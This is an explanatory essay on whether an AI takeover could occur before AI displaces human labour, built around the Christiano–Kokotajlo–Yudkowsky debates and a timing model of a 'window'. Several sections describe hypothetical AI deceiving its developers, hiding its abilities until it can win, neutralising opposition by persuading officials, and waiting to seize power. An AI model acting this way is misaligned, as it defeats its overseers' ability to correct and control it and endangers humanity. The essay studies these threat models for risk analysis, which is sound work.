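# Could an AI takeover come before AI replaces human workers? Adoption lags and the order of events

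## Two ways of losing control to AI, and what each one needs

Researchers who study the long-term risks of AI worry that humans could lose control of civilization's direction, and they describe two main ways this could happen. In a *sudden takeover*, AI systems deliberately seize control over days to months, against human wishes. In *gradual disempowerment*, humans lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture, and nobody has to seize control. Most of the older writing on existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction, or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects) dealt with takeover. Gradual disempowerment drew much less attention until 2025.

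Gradual disempowerment can't happen until customers adopt AI, but a takeover might not depend on adoption. Suppose a company trains a model that could do all accounting work, but no firm uses it. Accountants keep their jobs and whatever influence they have over the economy. Yet the model has its abilities as soon as training ends, including any that a takeover would require.

Public debate often uses "loss of control" for both, but the phrase has no settled meaning. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, compared existing definitions and found that they differ even on whether control could be regained. The Singapore Consensus, a 2025 statement of research priorities, describes "no clear path to regaining control", while the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI does not necessarily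 imply that the loss is permanent. One bill before the US Senate would count any system that "deviates from rules established by human designers or operators", which includes many ordinary malfunctions. Working out which event comes first requires narrower definitions.

### What counts as a takeover

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), the philosopher Adam Bales uses the word "takeover" only for cases in which AI systems disempower humanity by "actively seizing power". He regards two other routes to disempowerment as real, but they fall outside this definition because no AI system takes power from humanity by its own action. In one, a group of people uses AI to seize power for themselves. In the other, the world fills up with so many AI systems that humans can no longer understand it well enough to shape it.

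An AI system that picks its actions to promote some goal has a reason to seek power, almost regardless of what the goal is. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. Bales follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in using "power" to mean roughly anything, such as money or computing equipment, that helps many kinds of agents pursue many kinds of goals. Power-seeking is a worry because nobody has solved the technical problem of giving AI systems goals that reliably respect human flourishing, and because such systems may become both more capable and more numerous than people. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, and he calls the existing arguments speculative, but he grants the premise in order to ask whether humans would lose power if AI gained it.

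It does not directly follow from AI systems gaining power that humans would lose it, because "power" has two senses. *Power-to* is the capacity to do things, and *power-over* is the capacity to get others to do what they otherwise would not. Illegitimate power over someone always disempowers that person, but someone can gain power-to without anyone else losing power. For example, a researcher who cures cancer grows rich, and everyone else gains in health. Instrumental convergence is a claim about power-to, so it does not by itself imply that humans would be disempowered. To reach that conclusion, one also has to show that AI systems would use their power to control people or would take resources that people need.

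Bales also distinguishes three kinds of loss. *Domination* means that AI holds illegitimate power over humans. *Incapacitation* means that people can no longer build decent lives, because they lack food, shelter or the freedom to use them. *Disenfranchisement* means that humanity has lost its influence over the decisions that shape civilization. One kind can occur without the others. For example, if humans kept the Earth and AI systems ran the rest of the galaxy, people might live well and still have no say in most of what happened. Much of what writers fear from gradual disempowerment is, at least at first, the disenfranchisement of people who still live well.

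In Bales's analysis, AI systems would have a motive to control people only if their capabilities fell in what he calls a "Goldilocks zone". Below it, they could not control people. Far above it, they would gain little from human labor and have little to fear from human resistance. Even inside the zone, force might be a poor choice, since trade often takes fewer resources than war and people could fight back with whatever AI they still controlled. An AI that wanted every available resource, however, could ruin humanity without passing through any such zone. If AI could seize power while people still did most of the work, it would probably be in the Goldilocks zone, because it would still need them. That need would end only with *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems and machines that could maintain and reproduce themselves without any humans.

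*Takeover capability* is the level at which AI systems could carry out a takeover if they tried, given the access they have. Access matters because a model with free access to a data center can do things that the same model cannot do from inside a chat window. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list the conditions for a catastrophe that AI systems bring about on their own as capability, autonomy, access, persistence, strategic competence and weak safeguards. They caution that even all of these together would not guarantee one. The list does not require AI to have any particular share of the economy. Access is the condition closest to such a requirement, since firms and governments grant it, and critics focus on that point.

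*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses the Chilean coup of September 11, 1973, as a historical parallel. Salvador Allende's coalition had raised its share of the vote from 36 to 44 percent only six months earlier, but the army still seized power, and the dictatorship lasted 17 years. The generals did this without replacing Chile's workers. However, they already had weapons, which an AI system in a laboratory does not, so the coup is better evidence that a seizure of power can be quick than that it can start without armed force.

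A takeover counts as "sudden" if the seizure of control is quick, however long the build-up took. Many accounts, including Chin's, tie a takeover to a fast *takeoff*. Takeoff is the passage from AI with modest effects to AI far more capable than humans, and writers dispute how fast it would be and how to measure its speed. They usually attribute a fast takeoff to an *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in capability that AI drives by doing AI research. Either would make a takeover easier to imagine, but the definition requires neither. AI could improve slowly for twenty years and then seize control in a week. Humans may also lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI before the visible seizure. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo calls this the *point of no return*, and it may matter more than the seizure itself.

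### How people could lose influence without a seizure

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper for that year's International Conference on Machine Learning, is the standard statement of the other route. Kulveit and colleagues begin by asking why societies serve their members as well as they do. Part of the answer is that people have explicit control through voting and choosing what to buy. Another part is dependence. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to make it and pass it on. An institution that needs people has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content, even if nobody in charge cares about them. AI that replaced human labor and thought would remove that reason, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that it would also weaken the explicit controls. The argument doesn't require a jump in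 capability or an AI system that intends harm.

Gradual loss of control needs adoption at every step. In the economy, firms have to replace workers with AI and then let it make decisions before wages and household spending lose influence over what gets produced. In the state, ministries and police forces have to run on AI before a government can do without its citizens' cooperation. In culture, people have to read and watch what AI produces, and talk to AI. The steps also reinforce one another. For example, companies that no longer rely on workers lobby for rules that suit companies without workers, but only after they have made the change themselves.

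Chin describes the gradual route similarly. AI systems with general capabilities come into widespread use, then push people out of paid work, and people lose their autonomy as a result. He compares this to the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, when American stock indices fell and rebounded within half an hour and almost $1 trillion of market value briefly vanished. The move to automated trading that made the crash possible had taken years. Prices recovered the same day, so the episode illustrates how dependence builds up but is weak evidence about whether people could lose control for good.

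The loss of control must also be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count humanity as permanently disempowered only when it has lost both meaningful influence over civilization's course and any realistic means of regaining it, though they allow that people might be alive and prosperous throughout. Delegation alone does not meet this test, because a firm that can readily replace its AI accountant with a human has given up nothing lasting. Heavy adoption is therefore necessary but not sufficient for the gradual route. Some critics, including Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubt that societies would let the process go that far without resisting.

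Mass unemployment need not be the first sign of trouble, though. The argument covers culture and the state as well as jobs, so people could lose influence while most of them are still working. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first in the sequence because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. Its example is the social media recommendation algorithm, which it blames for radicalizing politics, shifting elections and reducing trust in institutions, all within a decade of deployment. It cites only one source for this, from 2014, which is weak support for the claim about elections in particular. The point about timing is stronger, because these systems reached a large part of humanity without first replacing the workforce.

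*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes how something similar might happen inside paid work. (Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud co-wrote both this paper and the one with Kulveit.) People will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with AI that works alone. If the teams win because they are faster, and their work reflects their human members' values less faithfully than unaided work would, then important work will drift away from human values while humans are still employed to do it.

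The paper's data are about individuals. Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where the first two authors work, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe problem, a serious potential to distort beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users had the assistant script their romantic messages word for word, and a few who sent AI-drafted messages later regretted it ("it wasn't me"). Users also rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm more favorably than average, so their ratings would do little to limit the problem. These findings cover only potential harm in chats with one company's product and are far from showing who would control an economy, but they do make the mechanism less hypothetical.

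AI can erode human influence through culture or conversation only if people use it, but this kind of use spreads faster than the kind in which a firm reorganizes and lays off staff.

### From being able to do the work to doing it

Jedlička borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to walk through it. People make choices both when they invent a technology and when they adopt it. The terms used to describe a gradual loss of control must therefore distinguish invention from adoption.

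*Displacement capability* is the level at which AI could do most paid work at a competitive cost if everyone adopted it. A robot that fixes pipes as well as a plumber at ten times the price does not count. *Realized displacement* is the share of work that AI has taken over from people. If a model can do all accounting but nobody uses it, realized displacement in accounting is zero. The *adoption lag* is the time between AI being able to do a kind of work and AI actually doing most of it. There is no single lag for the whole economy, since the spread of AI, which economists call diffusion, might happen at very different speeds in bookkeeping and bricklaying.

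Takeover capability has no obvious counterpart to realized displacement, because a takeover doesn't depend on anyone buying it. An AI system with the required capability and access could act at once, whatever the employment figures were. This makes possible *the window*, the period when a takeover is feasible and people still largely run the economy. The window opens when AI reaches takeover capability and closes when AI runs most of the economy. If those events came in the opposite order, there would be no window. The closing of the window wouldn't mean safety, since a takeover might be even easier once AI ran the power stations and payrolls.

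Either route could therefore come first. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) treats gradual disempowerment as what happens by default "if nothing more dramatic goes wrong first", and adds that other failures could arrive earlier and faster. Because the order matters, an important question is whether slow adoption would leave a period when a takeover is feasible and people still run the economy.

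## The argument that a takeover could come before the economy changes

The idea that AI could take over while people still run the economy came out of a dispute about economic growth. In 2018 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. If he is right, AI will visibly transform the economy before it reaches its most dangerous level, which leaves little time for a takeover while people still run the economy. Daniel Kokotajlo argued in 2020 that the danger could come first. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued the same in a debate with Christiano the following year.

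### Christiano's forecast

World output doubles about every 25 years, as Scott Alexander notes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year would require 100 percent. Christiano also expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. He thought growth would pass through the rates in between rather than jump from 3 percent to a far higher rate. People usually call this a "slow takeoff", although the world economy has never grown at anything near these rates.

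Christiano argued that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI system, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that would raise growth and military power by almost as much. Investors would fund the weaker system first, because if a developer could raise enough money to train a system able to take over the world, another developer could have profited six months earlier by spending half as much on a system that only transformed the economy. Christiano granted that the AI of his day was slow to deploy, but he expected very powerful AI to be fast to deploy and the systems in between to take an intermediate time.

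The discussion of *A slow takeoff might still look fast* includes an example of the speeds involved. Suppose AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Human output is 100, and AI output triples every year. The first one-year doubling of total output, from 200 to 400, happens when AI output goes from 100 to 300. Four years before that year began, AI output was only about 1, so total output rose from about 101 to 200 over those four years, and a little ordinary growth in human output would make that more than a doubling. This economy meets Christiano's criterion, even though AI went from producing almost nothing to producing half of total output in four years. If AI output grew tenfold each year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when AI output was only an eighth of human output, and the four years before it would look fairly normal.

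However, the economy can grow without AI displacing workers. In the example, human output never falls, and nobody has to lose a job. Christiano's criterion does require people to use AI.

Economic change has mostly been gradual. British output, for instance, followed a smooth curve through the Industrial Revolution. But when AI Impacts, a research group, compared Christiano's criterion with long-run economic data, it found exceptions between 10,000 BC and 4,000 BC, when output apparently doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. Figures that old are little more than guesses about population. Christiano wasn't certain that takeoff would be gradual, and put the odds of a fast one at about one in three.

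### Growth and the point of no return as separate effects

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), Kokotajlo argued that forecasters rely too much on economic growth to judge how close dangerous AI is and how fast it will arrive. He thinks they should care about the point of no return, which may come years before growth speeds up. He described this as a "strong opinion, lightly held".

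He argues that faster growth would be a result of better AI and probably not a cause of it, since nothing else, including space mining, fusion power and 3D printing, seems likely to speed up the world economy within the next twenty years or so. Using growth to predict AI would be like using global temperatures to predict how much coal and oil people will burn. A point of no return caused by AI would also be a result of better AI, but the abilities that cause it may not be the ones that raise growth, and either set of abilities would take time to have its effect. Anyone who expects faster growth and the point of no return to arrive together must therefore show that the abilities arrive together and the delays are similar, or that the differences cancel out.

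Kokotajlo supports this by considering two cases. If all the important AI skills are closely related, AI would go quickly from being unable to do anything important to doing everything well, and the point of no return would probably come shortly before growth took off. If the skills arrive separately, the ones that raise growth could come before or after the dangerous ones, so growth would be a poor guide to when that point would come.

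This shows that the two events could be years apart, but it mostly leaves open which comes first. Kokotajlo allows in the post that the point of no return could come years after growth accelerates. In a later review of the post, he made the stronger claim that the point of no return will probably come first and that most of the risk from AI lies in such cases. To support this, he needs reasons to think that a takeover requires less of AI than an economic transformation does, or that it takes less time.

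He offers several reasons. Politics or war may be easier for AI to master than the work of an entire economy, and researchers have previously misjudged the order in which AI acquires skills. Cost could also matter. New abilities tend to appear first in very expensive systems, and AI can't replace most workers until it is cheaper than they are. A system that cost a million dollars a day to run, or about $365 million a year, would be far too expensive to replace an accountant. But a government or a large company could afford it, and the expense might be worthwhile if the system was very smart and secretly directed a political faction.

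A takeover might also be quicker than a large rise in world output. To raise output, companies have to design new products and robots, test them, and build factories and chip plants. They also have to compete with established firms that have already paid for their equipment. By comparison, Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and Kokotajlo suspects that politics is faster than war. Governments might also prevent growth on purpose. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale, so the economy would carry on as usual while AI became very capable.

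An AI system might not need to seize anything at first. Kokotajlo thinks it would be enough to neutralize the opposition, because delay would then favor the AI. If a company had used a defective safety method on the system, the system would only need to convince officials that the method had worked, and many respected people would already be telling them so. In 2020 he described the opposition as a tiny group of researchers and "weirdos" who write blog posts. That description is now out of date, because the European Union's code of practice covers loss of control, and an AI system would have more people to convince. Kokotajlo also does not expect rivalry between AI systems to save humanity, since European empires conquered other peoples while fighting each other.

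Some of Kokotajlo's other routes to an early point of no return aren't takeovers. A company that dismissed the risks could use AI to win the argument against its critics. AI persuasion tools could damage public reasoning so badly that societies could no longer solve the problem. Someone could also cause an existential catastrophe by accident or on purpose, and he notes that dozens of actors can already do that while none can accelerate world growth. These cases support his claim about growth as a metric better than they support a window, which requires AI systems that could take control.

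### How slow deployment could put the point of no return first

One of Kokotajlo's scenarios depends almost entirely on the adoption lag. Companies invent robots, self-driving cars and other technologies that could greatly raise growth, but several years pass before enough people use them to affect world output. In the meantime, a developer builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match humans at most intellectual work. The AGI is deceptively aligned, which means it appears to share its developers' goals but has different ones. It also needs time to bring about a point of no return, but much less than the other technologies need to spread, because it only has to neutralize its opposition.

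As a result, the point of no return comes before growth accelerates, even though the technologies that could have accelerated it came years before the AGI. For example, suppose the robots appear in 2030 and take eight years to spread, and the AGI appears in 2035 and takes one year to disable its opposition. Humans would lose their chance to reduce the risk in 2036, two years before growth would pick up in 2038.

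By the time the AGI exists in this scenario, weaker AI systems are extremely profitable, research is obviously accelerating, and many people are alarmed. Several projects are competing, and there have been smaller failures to learn from. Kokotajlo calls this a slow takeoff because he defines the term by conditions like these rather than by economic growth. Soon after the AGI appears, AI research speeds up drastically. By the time the earlier inventions are common enough to affect the economy, swarms of nanobots also exist, and annual growth goes from 3 percent to 300 percent without an intermediate period at 30 percent.

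The scenario is useful because it is consistent with much of what Christiano argues. Weaker AI does come first, and it could transform the economy if people adopted it quickly, but they don't. AI could be very profitable without noticeably raising growth because the world economy is so large that an industry can earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year and barely change the total.

A related scenario does not require deception. In it, research tools improve so quickly that laboratories have built several better generations of them by the time the first wave of inventions pushes economic growth above 3 percent. One of those generations can cause a point of no return, and does so soon after it appears.

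Both scenarios are less plausible if better AI shortens the deployment lag. Christiano made this objection when Kokotajlo discussed the post with him. He expected AI products to have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so companies could deploy each version and use it to speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one existed. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his mind. Neither had evidence that could settle the question, because nobody had yet deployed the kind of AI they were discussing.

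Kokotajlo also describes a case in which the economy meets Christiano's criterion and humans lose anyway. A government requisitions its country's major computing centers and works with a leading technology company to build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. This AI is bad at handling objects but good at science and at predicting people, and it soon neutralizes its opposition. Growth still rises gradually, because the AI is far too expensive to replace many workers, lacks computing power, and has to work around the restrictions placed on it. World output therefore doubles over four years before it doubles in one. An economist looking only at growth figures would conclude that takeoff had been slow, and might not notice that the point of no return had passed before growth began to rise. Christiano's criterion compares two growth rates, so it can't by itself show when a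 takeover became possible.

### Conquest before growth

Kokotajlo uses European colonialism as a historical precedent. By 1700, European powers directly ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies. They also dominated the oceans and held forts and harbors along the coasts of Africa and Asia. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity. Historians usually date the start of the Industrial Revolution to about 1760, and growth didn't really pick up until around 1850. Kokotajlo concludes that the rest of the world had probably passed its point of no return before growth accelerated. Christiano once described a slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, the 150 years between 1700 and 1850 would shrink to between 18 months and 15 years.

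Kokotajlo had looked at individual conquests earlier that year in *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020). The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque usually had only about a thousand European soldiers, but by 1513 he had carried out his plan to capture strategic ports around the Indian Ocean so that nobody else could trade there. Portugal was tiny, and Europe was poorer than the regions it was invading and had no obvious technological lead over them. Disease helped the Spanish in the Americas but not the Portuguese in Asia. Cortés's army was overwhelmingly made up of local allies, so he did not have to replace the population before ruling it.

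In the comments on *Against GDP*, a reader objected that European growth was already extraordinary by 1700, citing population growth in Britain of 0.14 percent a year. That rate doubles a population in 500 years. Sustained from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have multiplied the population by about 4,000, whereas typical estimates for that period are closer to 50. An observer with good data might therefore have noticed that something unusual was happening while the conquests were still under way.

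In the reader's modern version of the episode, American output doubles in 15 years, about as fast as it ever has, and then doubles again in 7. A cautious observer accepts that growth has entered a new phase only at the end of those seven years. Kokotajlo replied that on his figures 1700 was the earliest anyone could have been confident of a change, and that the point of no return had passed by then. But he conceded that the output of the leading countries is a better measure than world output, and that his data might be poor. He came to think that the Industrial Revolution was weaker evidence than he had supposed for a large gap between growth and the point of no return.

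He had never relied heavily on the analogy. Nothing in it clearly corresponds to an AI system that fails to share its makers' goals, and he warned in the post on the conquistadors that he is not a historian and that such cases prove nothing about AI. The conquerors' success is decent evidence that a seizure of power can happen without an economic boom first, but the conquerors, like the Chilean generals of 1973, were armed from the start.

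### Yudkowsky's version: regulators slow the economy but not the takeover

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Christiano debated the forecast in Christiano's 2018 essay in an online chat. Yudkowsky mainly expected world economic growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone, partly because he thought laws and bureaucracies would keep AI from changing the economy much until it was powerful enough to get around them.

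Most of his examples are of rules that would limit AI's effect on the economy. Researchers can already design a vaccine in a day, he said, and the rest of the time goes to bureaucracy, so designing one in an hour would gain almost nothing. He said governments could double output by opening their borders and letting people build houses. Since they forbid this, he expected them to forbid AI from building houses too. Flawless machine translation would not open up trade and migration, because language is only one of the barriers. He even suggested that the company that ends the world could also use its technology to make a true self-driving car, but that everyone would die a few years before regulators would have approved it.

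Yudkowsky attributed deployment lag largely to "adoption lag and regulatory lag and bureaucratic sclerosis". On this view, greater cleverness brings economic rewards only when it is enough to bypass the rules. For example, a version of e-gold, an early digital currency, that worked 10 percent better would still have been illegal, whereas Bitcoin escaped the regulators for long enough to become huge. An AI able to bypass governments in this way would also be very dangerous. By the time AI could transform the economy against resistance, it could therefore probably take over as well, and a takeover would not require regulatory approval.

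The argument is most convincing for medicine, housing and transport, where people often need official approval before they can do anything new. It is much less convincing for software. Yudkowsky seemed to recognize this, since he said if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income from AI, he would choose a lightly regulated product such as AI companions or OpenAI's coding model Codex.

Yudkowsky also had reasons unrelated to regulation to expect a sudden catastrophe. Chimpanzees have most of what a human brain has, but they can't get any of the way to the Moon, so a small change in design can bring a huge range of new abilities. Similarly, a nuclear pile behaves very differently when each neutron leads on average to 1.001 new ones instead of 0.999. He also thought that gradual progress in an AI's ability to deceive could cause a sudden change in its behavior. An AI that could hide 95 percent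 of what its actions meant would expect to get caught and would wait, but one that could hide everything might strike, even if it was only slightly more capable.

### Christiano's replies

Christiano didn't believe that regulation could hold back the whole world. When Yudkowsky asked where a general AI boom could happen, he listed factories, solar panels, robots, semiconductors, mining equipment, power lines and everything that goes into a data center. Some places might refuse to build these things, but he found it improbable that all of them would. Yudkowsky answered that the entire developed world rejects open borders, and that regulators in different countries copy each other's mistakes with almost perfect precision. His point is reasonable for migration, but it applies less well to chips and solar panels, which many governments pay companies to make.

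Christiano also argued that AI could become a large part of the economy without having many customers. He said Google was already about 1 percent of the American economy, and in his scenario Google and its peers would grow to 10 or 20 percent. He imagined Google spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research, and chip production expanding so fast that it drove up the price of everything chipmakers buy. Such spending counts toward output long before robots enter people's homes. It could therefore make growth accelerate while people still did most of the ordinary work, and fast growth would then be a warning that came while the window was still open.

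He thought self-driving cars would probably be common well before the end of the world, so the important question was whether companies could improve cars already on the road. The same would apply to any machine customers already own. A better model could reach these machines as a software update, which would remove much of the usual adoption lag.

His main disagreement, though, was about capability. He argued that earlier systems could do practically anything a world-ending system could do. If a system could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, a system that could do so in a month would have existed years earlier and would have done it first. He expected AI to double the speed of AI research, perhaps double it again six months later, and again three months after that. This would still be an intelligence explosion, but people could see it beginning. He thought that once AI matched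 human output in a field, it would take about a year, not weeks, to double its impact.

Christiano also argued that if a world-ending system can appear suddenly, then products worth $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky's reply was essentially that bureaucracy can block such products but not the catastrophe. Christiano said his "main update" from the conversation was understanding that Yudkowsky could believe in a model that was able to end the world but earned very little. Yudkowsky accepted this description but added that the system would also be the first to cross some threshold of generality, and Christiano rejected that part outright.

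Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky's view predicts crazy events at the end and nothing unusual beforehand. He proposed betting that the economy would grow 10 percent in a single year before any catastrophe, a bet Yudkowsky could win only after the catastrophe had happened. Christiano thought such a year very likely, though it might come too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky said his view didn't rule it out. He agreed that 10 percent growth would look like the start of Christiano's forecast if AI had clearly caused it and it wasn't a rebound from a pandemic.

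Christiano conceded that a very fast takeoff would be likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, or were unable to, and then one day became willing. He therefore accepts that an adoption lag could turn gradual progress into a jump, but he doesn't expect AI companies to leave their own most useful tool unused.

### What is about capability and what is about adoption

Alexander divides Yudkowsky's disagreements with Christiano into contingent and fundamental ones. The contingent ones are his claims that regulators slow the spread of useful AI and that an AI may hide its abilities until it can win. The fundamental ones are about whether capability improves smoothly or jumps, and what happens once AI can improve AI.

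Regulation concerns only adoption, as do Kokotajlo's points about factories and established firms. Hidden ability is harder to classify, because the capability exists but customers can't adopt what they don't know about. Alexander points out that such a period would look like disappointing growth, followed by a sudden leap once the AI no longer needed to hide. The claims about chimpanzees and nuclear piles concern only capability, and they would matter even if every firm adopted each new model on the day of its release.

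The contingent disagreements may matter as much as the fundamental ones for the order of events. Even if Christiano is right that AI improves smoothly, a takeover could come first if ordinary products take many years to spread and a takeover doesn't take that long. If he is wrong, AI might become dangerous before even enthusiastic customers had time to react. A window can be ruled out only if AI improves gradually and people adopt it quickly. Both conditions might well hold, so this argument doesn't show that a window is likely. It also assumes that an AI system could take over without first being deployed widely.

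Later forecasters have distinguished more clearly between what AI can do and what it is used for. In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* (2023), Alexander describes a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who measures takeoff by the share of human jobs, weighted by economic value, that AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for them. Davidson predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to being able to do 100 percent, and that significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. If firms took ten years to adopt each new ability, people would still be doing most of the work when superhuman AI arrived, but if firms took six months, AI could already be doing nearly all of it.

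## How an adoption lag changes which comes first

Slow adoption could let a takeover come first even if AI became able to do most jobs before it became able to seize power. A small model can show how slow adoption would have to be. Its dates and probabilities are illustrations chosen to make the arithmetic easy, not forecasts.

### A model with four quantities

Let *S* be the date when AI reaches takeover capability. Let *D* be the date when it reaches displacement capability, and let *L* be the adoption lag in years. AI actually does most of the work from the date *D* + *L* onward. The window opens at *S* and closes at *D* + *L*, so its length in years is

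*D* + *L* − *S*

whenever that number is positive. If the number is zero or negative, there is no window.

The model also includes the time an attempt takes, *e*. An AI system that started as soon as it could would finish at *S* + *e*, and people would still be doing most of the work if that date was earlier than *D* + *L*. A sudden takeover lasts days to months by definition, so *e* is usually small, though long preparation in secret would add to it. The example based on Kokotajlo's scenario has robots in 2030, an eight-year lag and AGI in 2035. If the robots' arrival counts as *D*, the window runs from 2035 to 2038, and the one-year attempt would end in 2036.

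The table gives three more sets of dates.

| Situation | *D* | *S* | *L* | *D* + *L* | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement capability first, slow adoption | 2030 | 2032 | 8 years | 2038 | 6 years |
| Displacement capability first, fast adoption | 2030 | 2032 | 1 year | 2031 | none |
| Takeover capability first | 2032 | 2029 | 5 years | 2037 | 8 years |

With slow adoption, a takeover becomes feasible six years before AI does most of the work, even though AI could do most jobs two years before it could take over. AI has the ability to do most jobs in 2030 and to take over in 2032, but firms need eight years to adopt it, so people still do most of the work until 2038. If the lag were one year and nothing else changed, AI would do most of the work from 2031, a year before it could take over. When takeover capability comes first, the lag lengthens an existing gap. In the last row,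 three of the eight years come from the order of the capabilities and five come from adoption.

The break-even lag is the value of *L* at which the window disappears. Setting *D* + *L* − *S* to zero gives *L* = *S* − *D*, so a window exists if the lag is longer than displacement capability's lead over takeover capability. With *D* in 2030 and *S* in 2032, the break-even lag is two years. If takeover capability comes first, *S* − *D* is negative and there is a window even with no lag. An attempt can finish inside the window only if the lag exceeds *S* − *D* + *e*, so a six-month attempt would raise the required lag from two years to two and a half.

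To deny that there will be a window, one therefore has to argue that AI will be able to do most jobs before it can take over, and that the gap will be longer than adoption takes. If adoption took ten years, AI would have to spend at least a decade able to do most paid work, probably including much of engineering and research, without being able to take over. That is hard to believe if AI keeps improving during the decade. A one-year gap is much easier to believe, so whether there will be a window depends heavily on the size of *L*.

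### Adoption as a curve instead of a date

Firms would hand over their work to AI at different times. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the last users adopt them. The usual mathematical version is the logistic curve, on which the ratio of the work AI does to the work people do grows by the same factor every year.

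The ratio of AI work to human work is 1 to 9 when AI does 10 percent of the work and 9 to 1 when it does 90 percent, an 81-fold increase. If adoption takes *T* years to go from 10 to 90 percent, the ratio grows by a factor of 81^(1/*T*) each year.

Suppose AI does 10 percent of the work in 2031 and takes eight years to reach 90 percent. The ratio of AI's share to humans' share then grows by a factor of about 1.73 each year. It rises from 0.11 to 0.19 by 2032, when AI does about 16 percent of the work. If AI takes only two years to reach 90 percent, the yearly factor is 9, so the ratio reaches 1 in 2032 and AI does 50 percent of the work.

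If takeover capability arrives in 2032, people still do 84 percent of the work on the eight-year curve and half of it on the two-year curve. On the eight-year curve, AI's share reaches 25 percent in 2033, 50 percent in 2035 and 90 percent in 2039. The window therefore lasts three years if it closes when AI does half the work and seven years if it closes at 90 percent, so two people could agree about every date and still disagree about its length. Half is the natural threshold if the adoption lag means the time until AI does *most* of the work. But the last tenth of the work could be especially important if it includes repairing power stations or making chips.

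### Uncertain dates

Nobody knows *S* or *D*, but whether a window exists depends only on whether *S* − *D* is less than the lag, *L*. Suppose *S* − *D* follows a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of three years. Either capability is then equally likely to come first, and there is about a two-in-three chance that they arrive within three years of each other.

The chance of a window is 50 percent with no adoption lag, about 63 percent with a one-year lag, and about 95 percent with a five-year lag.

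The lag is uncertain too. Suppose it is also normally distributed, with a mean of five years and a standard deviation of two, and is independent of *S* − *D*. The variances add, so *S* − *D* − *L* has a mean of −5 and a standard deviation of √(9 + 4), or about 3.6 years. There is a window if this quantity is negative, which has a probability of about 92 percent. That is slightly less than the 95 percent for a fixed five-year lag, because adoption might be fast. If an attempt takes a year, there is about an 87 percent chance of enough time for it before displacement.

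These figures count a one-week window the same as a ten-year window. The chance of a window longer than two years is about 37 percent with a one-year lag and 84 percent with a five-year lag.

The high percentages also depend on the assumption that the two capabilities are equally likely to come first, and there is no data behind that assumption. Someone who thinks defeating human institutions is much harder than doing ordinary jobs might expect takeover capability to come three years later on average. A five-year lag would then give a 75 percent chance of a window, and a one-year lag only 25 percent. If takeover capability came ten years later on average, a five-year lag would give only about a 5 percent chance. These gaps are assumptions too, but in the model a lag of several years outweighs a modest lead for displacement capability.

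### Three questions that people often run together

People who ask whether AI will take over before it takes their jobs may be asking one of three questions. The first is whether AI will be able to take over before it can do most jobs, which means comparing *S* with *D*. The second is whether AI will already be doing most of the work when a takeover becomes feasible, which means comparing *S* with *D* + *L*. The third is whether an AI system will actually try to take over. We can't tell from the dates alone, because that depends on what AI systems want and on their chances of success.

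These questions are easy to confuse. Evidence that AI will be able to keep accounts, write software and diagnose patients long before it could defeat a government would show which capability comes first. It wouldn't show that accountants, programmers and doctors will have been replaced by the time a takeover is feasible, and in the first row of the table they have not been.

The chance of a takeover during the window is lower than the 92 percent chance that there is a window, because an AI system would also have to attempt a takeover and succeed. If the chance of that happening, given a window, is 5 percent, the overall chance is 0.92 × 0.05, or 4.6 percent. AI systems might never want to take over, or they might try and fail. They might also wait. An AI that still needed people to run the power stations would have a reason to delay its attempt until machines ran them, after the window had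 closed. The takeover would then come after displacement, even though it had been feasible for years.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review published by the research organization RAND, similarly separates forecasts of when a capability will first exist, probably inside the company that developed it, from forecasts of when people will build it into widely used products and when it will measurably change society. An AI researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labor until 2045 may both be correct. In the timing model, *D* would then be about 2030 and *L* at least 15 years. Neither forecast includes a value for *S*, so together they don't show whether there would be a window.

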